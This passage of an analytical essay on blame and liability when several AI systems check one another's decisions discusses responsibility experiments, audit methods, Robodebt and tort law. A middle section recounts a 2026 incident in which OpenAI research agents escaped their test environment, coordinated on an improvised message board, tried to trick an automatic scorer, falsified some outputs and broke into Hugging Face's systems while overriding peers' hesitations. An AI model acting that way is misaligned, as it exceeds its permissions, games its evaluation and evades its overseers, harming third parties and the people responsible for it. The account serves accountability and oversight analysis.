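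Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The number of actions did not change how responsible participants thought the developer was. Participants could also reject all the available actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because doing nothing would not have helped.

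An official who can only forward an approved list is like the participants who had only one action. On the account of control given earlier, she would be right to feel less responsible. More troubling, the other groups felt responsible after a crash that none of their available actions could have prevented. Giving the official a second option might therefore make her feel responsible without giving her control over the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

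People may also check less well without noticing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had apparently already marked for defects. The robot's marks were perfect for three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those who worked after the robot found 3.3 and so missed about twice as many.

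Both groups searched almost all of each board, took about the same time and said they felt responsible. The most likely explanation is that those who worked after the robot looked at the defects without noticing them. The evidence is modest, since it rests on five defects and a difference that would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. But if this explanation is right, the ministry could not detect the problem by recording how long the official spends on each list or asking her whether she takes her job seriously.

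Supervisors' confidence seems to be an equally poor guide to whether they have found the defects in an AI's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote software. The supervisors ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied greatly.

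Experiments on human pairs suggest that hiding the first inspector's verdict from the second helps. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do when they look for tumours. Second inspectors who could not see the first inspector's marks showed no sign of reduced effort, while those who could see them searched for less time than the first inspectors did. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both arrangements, so a second check was useful even when the second inspector made less effort. Pairs who worked without seeing each other's marks also raised more false alarms than people working alone, a trade-off similar to the ministry's between wrongful freezes and wrongful refusals.

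Earlier research that Cymek reviews suggests that people relax most when their partners are reliable. In one study, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. This is a problem for an institution whose checkers are usually right, because its staff will have the least practice at catching the rare list that all the checkers get wrong. Whoever decided to show the official three approvals before she had looked at the evidence herself is therefore partly to blame for what she misses.

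### The missing experiment

There seems to be no experiment yet on how people assign blame when AI systems with different values check each other. The two-machine car scenario includes a monitor but leaves out the developers, and Carro and Lagnado's divided AI has two parts that don't check each other. Researchers could base a new experiment on the ministry's case.

Participants would read about the wrongful freeze. The researchers would randomly vary how many AI systems had approved the list (one, two or three), whether the same developer trained them all, whether they followed different published values, and whether the official could hold the list back. The harm and the official's conduct would stay the same. Other participants would read about a checker that blocked the freeze on the fraud ring, because people may judge a wrongful refusal differently.

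Participants would separately rate, from 0 to 100, how much each system, each developer, the official, the minister and the ministry were to blame. They would also say who owes the victims an explanation and who should pay. Because the ratings would not have to add up to a fixed total, adding more systems would not automatically lower the ratings of the official and the ministry. Such ratings vary a lot from person to person. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the researchers would need about 140 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

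A second part could borrow from Nguyen and colleagues by telling participants that the AI systems cannot bear fault and asking them to rate everyone else again. One group would repeat the ratings without being told this, to show how much people change their answers anyway. Because the story has three developers, the researchers could also see whether the blame for B's approval goes to B's developer, to a competitor or to the official.

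Such ratings would still be weak evidence of how officials behave, so the researchers should also give real caseworkers lists with planted errors. Some caseworkers would see no AI verdict, some one approval and some three. Another group would learn of the three approvals only after reaching their own conclusions. The researchers should count the errors each group finds and check whether its members can explain the evidence, rather than rely on time spent, because the students who worked after the robot spent just as long on each board as those who worked alone.

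## Incidents and the reconstruction of causes

Real failures show whether anyone comes forward, to whom they answer, and what follows, which experiments on blame cannot show. None of the cases below involved differently aligned AI systems appointed to check each other, but they bear on the ministry's case because several parties could have stopped the harm and people later disagreed about who should answer for it.

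### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, using weaker safeguards than in the versions it offers customers. It intended the agents to work offline and separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, played a smaller part.

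Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

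OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting a cheat. In either case, the agents had gone far outside their instructions, and some noted this in their reasoning.

The agents also checked each other informally. Their messages included requests for consent, orders to hold and vetoes, although nobody had given any agent authority over another. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had received permission. The first agent resembled a checker that finds a flaw in a list but approves the list because another system did.

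Other agents refused to take part, and one exchange ended a plan to email the owner of a dataset. These refusals stopped particular acts, but the attack continued because the remaining agents did not need the approval of those that refused.

One agent came close to being a ringleader. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. But it was a single run of a model, not a lasting party that anyone could question or punish. OpenAI quarantined the whole research model, which makes sense as a precaution whether or not any of its runs could deserve blame.

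### Who knew what before the attack

People at OpenAI had several chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team made repairs and testing resumed. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July.

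OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. As with the ministry's two offices, but in a real case, the organisation had the information, but it had not reached the people deciding whether to restart. That is a reason both to hold the organisation responsible and to find out whose job it was to pass the information on.

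The staff on call in June are the easiest people to blame, but the published accounts do not show how much authority they had. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests the old rules were unclear. If so, the people who wrote them, or failed to write them, share the blame.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report, in a passage quoted by Axios, that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter account it wrote that they "should have". "Could have" means only that the company had a chance to prevent the breach, while "should have" comes close to an admission of negligence.

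OpenAI ran AI monitors over the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The people who built the test did not intend what happened, although METR notes their estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The test's makers therefore contributed to the harm, but OpenAI was better placed to notice that its agents kept trying tasks they could not solve.

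### The limits of the outside investigation

METR's investigation was partly independent. OpenAI chose the period it covered, supplied the records, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgments about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

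The larger limit was the investigation's scope. The agreement described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not which manager should have prevented it. Outsiders learned about the warning signs mainly from OpenAI, which had missed them.

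The records were also too long for people to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that language models process). It delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One agent, for example, had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. An AI analyst suggested that this was less worrying than it seemed, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

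A ministry might use an AI system to investigate a wrongful freeze. If that system treats three approvals as evidence that the decision was reasonable, it will repeat the error it is meant to explain. Using a system from a fourth developer might help, though earlier studies found that models from different companies also make similar mistakes.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents involving AI agents, with access to the models and their training data. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

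### What OpenAI accepted and what it disputes

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, informed Hugging Face, and made its role public the next day. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said OpenAI had got in touch to take responsibility. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

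Hannes Cools, a social scientist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that describing an AI agent as acting on its own deflected some criticism from OpenAI, because "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". He is right that people made that decision, but OpenAI's August account discusses the missing safeguards and monitors at length and concludes that the incident "should never have occurred". The account doesn't name any employee who made any of the decisions.

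According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that the incident was a complete mistake but rejected California's description of the company's conduct. He also defended the gradual release of AI products, arguing that some risks appear only in real use. That defence fits this case poorly because OpenAI had not released the research model and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

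OpenAI has accepted that it must explain the breach and has admitted serious mistakes, but it disputes much of the blame and the legal claims. So far it has answered mostly as a company, through its chief executive.

### Inquiries up to late November 2026

Public authorities responded quickly. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and said that continuing to test after staff had detected the behaviour was reckless (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

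Hawley also led a Senate hearing on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). That is the closest existing practice to the ministry's arrangement, although a developer that monitors its own models lacks the independence a rival's system would provide. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

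The day before, a public interest law group had sued OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the suit meritless.

California's suit followed on 16 November. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the suit names two OpenAI entities and no individuals. No court has tested the allegations.

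Much of the dispute is about what someone has to foresee to be at fault. OpenAI says that its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". Bonta replies that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, as quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Both statements could be true. By Thompson's standard, it is enough that somebody should have expected the agents to leave their test environment, which will be easy to show if the state proves its account of the earlier warnings.

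An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about uneven enforcement, but it is a weak excuse, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

California also alleges that the problem continued after the first fixes. According to the complaint, another agent left its test environment during training on 20 September. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours until people intervened. A few weeks earlier, the company had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of one of the most severe alerts. If the allegation is correct and this alert was among the most severe, the new rule did not work in this case.

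### Incidents that outsiders learn about late or never

Axios reports that Meta and Anthropic have also said their models attacked real systems during pre-release tests. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa* reports that Claude models broke into the production systems of three organisations during security evaluations, and that one model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

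Victims can't demand an answer if nobody tells them about an incident. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of those incidents public when the state sued. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, so many of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody. But outsiders could not check this, and the state says OpenAI responded inadequately to its demand for documents in September.

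The complaint mentions Australian government websites among the targets, and TecnoAndroid's summary of it mentions foreign government databases containing sensitive health data. A patient cannot ask why an agent reached her records if neither the company nor the government has told her that it did. Hugging Face was better placed to ask, because it found the intrusion itself.

### Robodebt: several human checks that failed

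An older case from Australia involved much simpler software and many more human checks. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the government spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year, compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight, and demanded repayment of apparent overpayments. People with irregular work could appear to owe money they did not. Any official could have understood the calculation, so nobody could blame the errors on opaque software.

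The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income was not consistent with the law. The proposal still went to the cabinet in 2015, with an assurance that it needed no new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and officials left its advice in draft.

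The Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office during its 2017 investigation. The office's report did not settle whether the debts were lawful, and the government used it to defend the scheme. A review tribunal rejected some individual debts. The department did not file appeals, which would have risked a binding ruling, and kept using the method.

The lawyers were right but had no power to stop the scheme. The Ombudsman relied on information from the departments it was investigating, and the tribunal could cancel a debt but not the method behind it. The ministry's checkers have a veto, but like the Ombudsman, they rely on information from the body whose decisions they check.

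Named people had to answer for Robodebt. Ministers, department heads and government lawyers were legally required to testify in public. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, who was the minister when the proposal went to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding. In a sealed chapter, the Commission also recommended further action against individuals.

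The follow-up was slower and less complete. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. It named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, but it could not sanction people who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had decided in June 2024 not to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. An inspector then criticised the anti-corruption commission's head for staying involved despite a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the commission reversed its decision.

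The Robodebt inquiry thus went much further towards establishing individual responsibility than the Hugging Face case had by November 2026. The comparison is partly unfair, because the Commission reported more than three years after the scheme ended, while only four months had passed since the breach. Part of the difference may also be that a royal commission can compel people to testify about who read which advice, whereas METR depended on an invitation. A ministry that wants its officials and suppliers to be accountable should therefore establish the power to question them before anything goes wrong.

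### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Even an inquiry with every power it needs has to work out which contribution caused the harm. Researchers have tried to automate this for teams of AI agents. An early benchmark, Who&When (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), contains records of failed tasks in which people have marked the agent that made the decisive mistake and the step at which it happened. Other language models are then tested on identifying both from the records. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

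Those scores date from the start of this research and are weak evidence of what models can do now. The benchmark also assumes that each failure has one culprit. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of its records, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate the work stayed silent throughout the decisive error and was not marked as the culprit. If the wrongful list were a case in such a test, a model would get full marks for naming only A, even though two checkers approved the list.

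More complete records would help, but their contents matter. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed its procedure from evidence that would let someone judge whether the decision was sound. A log with three approvals is evidence of the first kind. To judge the decision, an inquiry would need the case file as each system received it, the version of each system, and the reasons for each approval. Solozobov argues that decisions spread over several agents are especially hard to reconstruct because the evidence and the responsibility are spread over them too. His argument is conceptual, and he has not yet tested the part about multiple agents.

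### An audit step by step

Du and Chen's Audita, which they published in August 2026, combines records that are hard to falsify with a calculation of who caused what. They designed it mainly for teams of robots, but it could be applied to the ministry as follows:

1. **Record.** Each system signs every message it sends, cites the messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. C's approval would cite A's proposal. At regular intervals the recorder seals the log with a code that exposes any later change.
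2. **Define the bad outcome.** The operator specifies what went wrong, for example that the bank froze the account of somebody who had broken no law.
3. **Trace back.** The audit collects all verified messages that led to the outcome, and also notes any required message that nobody sent.
4. **Discard what had no effect.** If B's refusal had already closed a file when C's refusal arrived, the audit would clear C of causing the result.
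5. **Grade the causes.** Using a later version of Halpern's theory, the audit looks for the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the outcome. In the ministry's two cases, this gives the same degrees of responsibility as Chockler and Halpern's measure.
6. **Replay.** It runs the systems again without each supposed cause and drops any cause whose removal does not make the outcome sufficiently less likely.
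7. **Compare with duties.** It checks whether each party broke a duty registered for it beforehand. A party is culpable only if it broke a duty and also contributed to the outcome.

The last step distinguishes a careless party that made no difference from a careful party that did. It also allows the audit to conclude that nobody was culpable. Du and Chen tested this on 300 simulated accidents without a culprit. Audita identified no culprit in any of them, whereas language models acting as judges identified one every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

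They also compared the methods on real failures by teams of language models solving arithmetic problems. The error in the table is the distance between a method's assignment of responsibility and the correct one, so lower is better.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the record and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Replay with one step changed at a time | 0.408 |
| Average contribution across all groupings of agents | 0.223 |
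| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without access to them | 0.159 |

The comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen define the correct assignment in terms of duties and Halpern's degrees, which Audita is built to calculate. The judge was also a model from 2024, and a current one might do better. When the smallest of three models ran the tests, averaging over groupings had an error of 0.041, lower than Audita's 0.111. The results support the method as a way to apply one theory of responsibility consistently, but they cannot show that the theory is correct.

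### Causes outside the record

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: that investigators can rerun the systems exactly, that the parties influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. The Hugging Face agents would have violated the second assumption, since they communicated through a channel that nobody had intended for messages. A signature also proves only who sent a message, not that its contents are true. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained commands or outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases it found were small and obvious tests.

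The ministry would also have trouble with the first assumption. If the three developers host their own systems, the ministry probably cannot rerun them exactly. It would have to repeat each replay many times and settle for a statistical estimate, and it would need the developers to keep old versions available.

A more basic difficulty is that the most important causes may predate the log. Suppose B and C both approve a wrongful list because similar training data left them unable to recognise a type of forged invoice. Audita could establish that both approvals were necessary for the freeze, but it could not trace them to the training data, because the systems never exchanged messages about that data. To do so, investigators would need two competing companies to grant the access to training data that METR has asked for.

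Someone with a valid key can also make an innocent party a genuine cause of harm. A corrupt insider could program A to propose a wrongful list only after C has approved a certain harmless one, which would make C's approval necessary for the later harm. Du and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, such a trick cannot make C culpable if C kept to its registered duties.

Du and Chen also prove that when careful parties can make honest mistakes, no test based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm. If B follows every rule, reasons consistently and still misreads the law, the audit will show that B caused the freeze but is not culpable. A family that could not pay its rent because of the freeze would then face a responsibility gap, even though the cause was well documented.

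### Whose values the audit applies

Somebody also has to decide what the duties are. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their cases the same and changed only the standard of duty, 69.8% of the culpability verdicts changed. They therefore insist that each verdict be accompanied by the standard used to reach it.

When checkers have different values, even a complete and perfectly preserved record can't resolve their central disagreement, which is whose interests should have come first. Suppose that only C refuses to freeze the fraud ring's accounts, because 300 innocent employees would go unpaid. C's degree of responsibility for the victims' lost savings is 1 under any standard. If the registry requires C to refuse whenever more than 100 innocent people would lose their wages, C did its duty. If it allows C to refuse only when the harm to innocent people exceeds the victims' losses, and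 the victims stood to lose more, C is culpable.

The ministry could let each developer register duties that match its system's values, but then every checker might be blameless by its own standard while the victims lose everything. It could instead impose a common standard for weighing employees against victims, but that would decide in advance whose values prevail on the question where it wanted the systems to disagree. A compromise is to let the systems judge differently within limits that parliament sets, such as a maximum number of days without money for rent. Audita treats human supervisors as parties too, so the log could include the decision to adopt those limits, signed by the official who made it.

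## What the law does when several systems contribute to a harm

A court can order somebody to pay for a wrongful freeze even if an audit finds nobody culpable. It can also award a victim nothing even though somebody was plainly to blame, because the law does not compensate every kind of loss. Suppose a baker on a wrongful list cannot pay her suppliers during the freeze, loses her largest customer and ends up $100,000 poorer.

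### Negligence and purely financial loss

If the baker sues for negligence, she has to prove that a defendant owed her a duty of care, broke it and so caused her loss. Causation is fairly easy to prove here, since any one refusal would have stopped the freeze. To decide whether a defendant was careless, American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

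Under the formula, adding a second checker can lower the standard of care for the first. Suppose A proposes 100 wrongful lists a year, each one that passes causes $100,000 in losses, and B's developer could cut B's miss rate from 10% to 5% for $100,000 a year. If B were the only checker, the improvement would prevent $500,000 in losses a year, so skipping it would be negligent. But if C independently catches nine in ten wrongful lists, the improvement prevents only $50,000 in losses a year, and B's developer could skip it without being negligent. The standard does not drop if B and C miss the same lists.

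The baker's main difficulty is showing that B's developer owed her a duty of care. Common-law courts are reluctant to make careless strangers pay for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury or property damage. She has no contract with the developer, and her property is undamaged. She would have to argue for an exception, for example that the developer had assumed responsibility towards the people on the lists.

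The fraud ring's victims have a weaker claim, because the ring took their money and the checkers only failed to help. English law seldom imposes a duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty of care in negligence to a woman who had called the emergency number before her former partner killed her. If the police owed no such duty to a caller they knew to be in danger, a software company is unlikely to owe one to savers it doesn't know.

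### Checkers as defective products

Under product liability, claimants have to show that a product was defective and caused their damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs products that reached it earlier.

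Parts of the new directive suit checkers well. When a product's specific purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to fulfil it. B could therefore be defective because it approved an unlawful list, just as a smoke alarm could be defective because it failed to sound. The court must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that customers are likely to use with B, so B's developer cannot ignore C. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely, though the developer can rebut the presumption. The developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the published research on shared errors would make that harder.

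None of this helps the baker, because the directive compensates only four kinds of damage: death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Her $100,000 of lost business is not one of them. If the freeze had stopped her from buying insulin and she had gone to hospital, she could claim for the injury and the financial losses that resulted from it. The directive covers a failure to block in principle, but most people on a wrongful list will have suffered harm that it does not compensate.

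American and European law both have rules on when a component's maker is liable. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the maker is liable if the component was defective. The maker is also liable if it substantially took part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made that product defective. The European Union also holds the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the whole product, unless the defect is due to the whole product's design or to instructions from that product's maker.

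Suppose B and C each perform as their contracts promise but miss the same lists. The combination is then defective, though perhaps neither component is. The ministry designed the combination, and under the directive someone who produces a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer. But a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and both require commercial activity. A ministry enforcing the law is hardly engaged in commercial activity. If an injury arose only from the combination, the victim could therefore have no one to sue under the directive, even though the ministry made the combination and could have tested it.

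### The ministry as employer or as user of a tool

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. This rule can't apply directly to B, because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* instead treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The article also discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline argued that its website's chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer.

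If C is the ministry's instrument, the ministry cannot disown C's approval. But a court must still decide when an instrument's mistake amounts to fault. It could borrow Himmelreich's comparison with a human decision-maker and hold the ministry liable whenever a government lawyer who made the same mistake would have been negligent. This seems a good rule, because the ministry would gain no legal advantage by replacing its lawyers with software.

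The comparison would not cover the developers, who are outside suppliers, but an American case suggests one way to hold them liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company selling hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. B's developer has similarly taken over a task that the ministry's lawyers used to do. However, the ruling only let the claim proceed, and it concerned discrimination, where purely financial loss is less of an obstacle to a claim.

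### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose the baker overcomes these obstacles and a court assigns 20% of the fault to A's developer, 30% to B's, 10% to C's and 40% to the ministry. B's developer is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the baker can collect the whole $100,000 from any liable party, which can then claim contributions from the others. The table shows who ultimately bears the loss. In the second row, the ministry pays the baker and absorbs the insolvent company's share. In the third, the solvent parties divide that share in proportion to their fault.

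| Rule | A's developer | C's developer | Ministry | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $20,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several, ministry absorbs B's share | $20,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, solvent parties divide B's share | $28,571 | $14,286 | $57,143 | $0 |

Somebody innocent of B's mistake has to bear the cost of B's insolvency. Joint and several liability places it on parties who were also at fault, which seems fairer than leaving it with the baker. It also fits the view that each of the mayor's two assassins is fully responsible for her death. The objection is that C's developer, whose fault was only 10%, might have to pay $100,000 at once because it is the easiest party to sue. It may later recover most of the money, but a small company could fail in the meantime.

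Proportionate liability also makes the victim depend on someone's estimate of each party's percentage, and mock jurors who gave identical first answers later divided an AI's share very differently. Jurisdictions compromise in various ways. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but only proportionately liable for losses such as emotional distress. The European Union's product rules require joint and several liability when several companies are liable for the same damage, and a company's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed. Member states may, but need not, set up a scheme to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money.

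### What California and Colorado have changed

American states have begun to adapt these general rules to AI. In October 2025, California's governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316*, which added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

All four parties in the baker's case fall under this section, because each developer built a system and the ministry used all three. But the section only stops them from arguing that the AI acted on its own. The baker would still need a valid claim, and B's developer could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the freeze or that B did not cause it. Defendants may also present evidence that others were at fault, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that analyses legislation. B's developer could therefore argue that C should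 have caught the mistake, which is probably a more useful defence than the barred one when several systems check each other.

Colorado has gone further by telling courts how to divide fault. The governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about somebody, such as whether to grant a loan or a public benefit. If that person sues for unlawful discrimination, the court must divide responsibility among the developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The act does not extend joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.

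The act also treats a component's maker as a developer if the maker knew that the component would become part of such a system. B's developer could therefore be liable in Colorado even if it considered its system a minor part of someone else's product.

The baker would probably gain nothing from the Colorado act. The Colorado General Assembly excluded technologies for preventing fraud, fighting money laundering and complying with sanctions, which are the most likely reasons to freeze an account. The rule for dividing fault covers only discrimination, and the act defines a deployer as someone who does business in the state, which would not obviously include a ministry. The ring's victims fall outside the act too, because their complaint is that the ministry left someone else's account open.

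The act's definition of "meaningful human review" is worth copying. It requires a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. An official with 1.2 seconds for each name could not meet that standard, so a ministry that adopted it would have to give her more time or stop calling her work a review.

### European duties without a European claim

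The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop a system, or have one developed, and put it into service under their own name. Deployers use it. Once the rules for high-risk systems start to apply, a provider will have to manage risks, document its system, build in automatic logs and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs. Anyone significantly affected by a decision may ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

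It is uncertain whether the ministry's systems would count as high-risk. Under one of the act's recitals, the high-risk law-enforcement category excludes systems that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings and systems that financial intelligence units use for administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law. Even if the act's duties apply, a breach does not by itself entitle the baker to compensation. She would have to use it as evidence in a claim under other law.

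In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The presumption would also have covered an AI's failure to produce an output, which could have included a checker's failure to flag a wrongful list. Because the proposal built on national fault rules, it could have helped claimants recover financial losses in countries that compensate them. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

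Data protection law may help the baker more. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can claim compensation for financial and emotional harm caused by unlawful use of their data, and each organisation responsible for the breach is liable for the whole damage. If A confused the baker with a fraudster of the same name, the ministry acted on inaccurate data about her. But if the ministry froze the account as part of a criminal investigation, a separate directive would apply. And a freeze based on accurate data and a misread statute might not break data protection law.

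### Whether the rules assume a single system

Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that legislators are writing these rules for a kind of AI that companies have already moved beyond. She says the rules assume that a human authorised a particular system to act and that the claimant can identify its developer. Both assumptions can fail when one company's agent delegates parts of a task to other companies' agents, because no human chose that combination and the company using the first agent may not know which others took part.

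She describes three resulting problems. Courts applying the component rule would not know whom to treat as the assembler, because an AI picked the components while it was working. Employer-style liability depends on somebody having authorised the act, but the chain of authorisation breaks when agents delegate across companies. Although courts could treat the developers as joint wrongdoers, they would have no basis for dividing fault without a record of what passed between the agents.

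Her argument does not fit the ministry as described so far. People there chose A, B and C, signed a contract with each developer and decided that every list needs three approvals. The baker knows whom to sue, but the kind of loss she suffered is a problem, and it would be the same problem if a single system had frozen her account.

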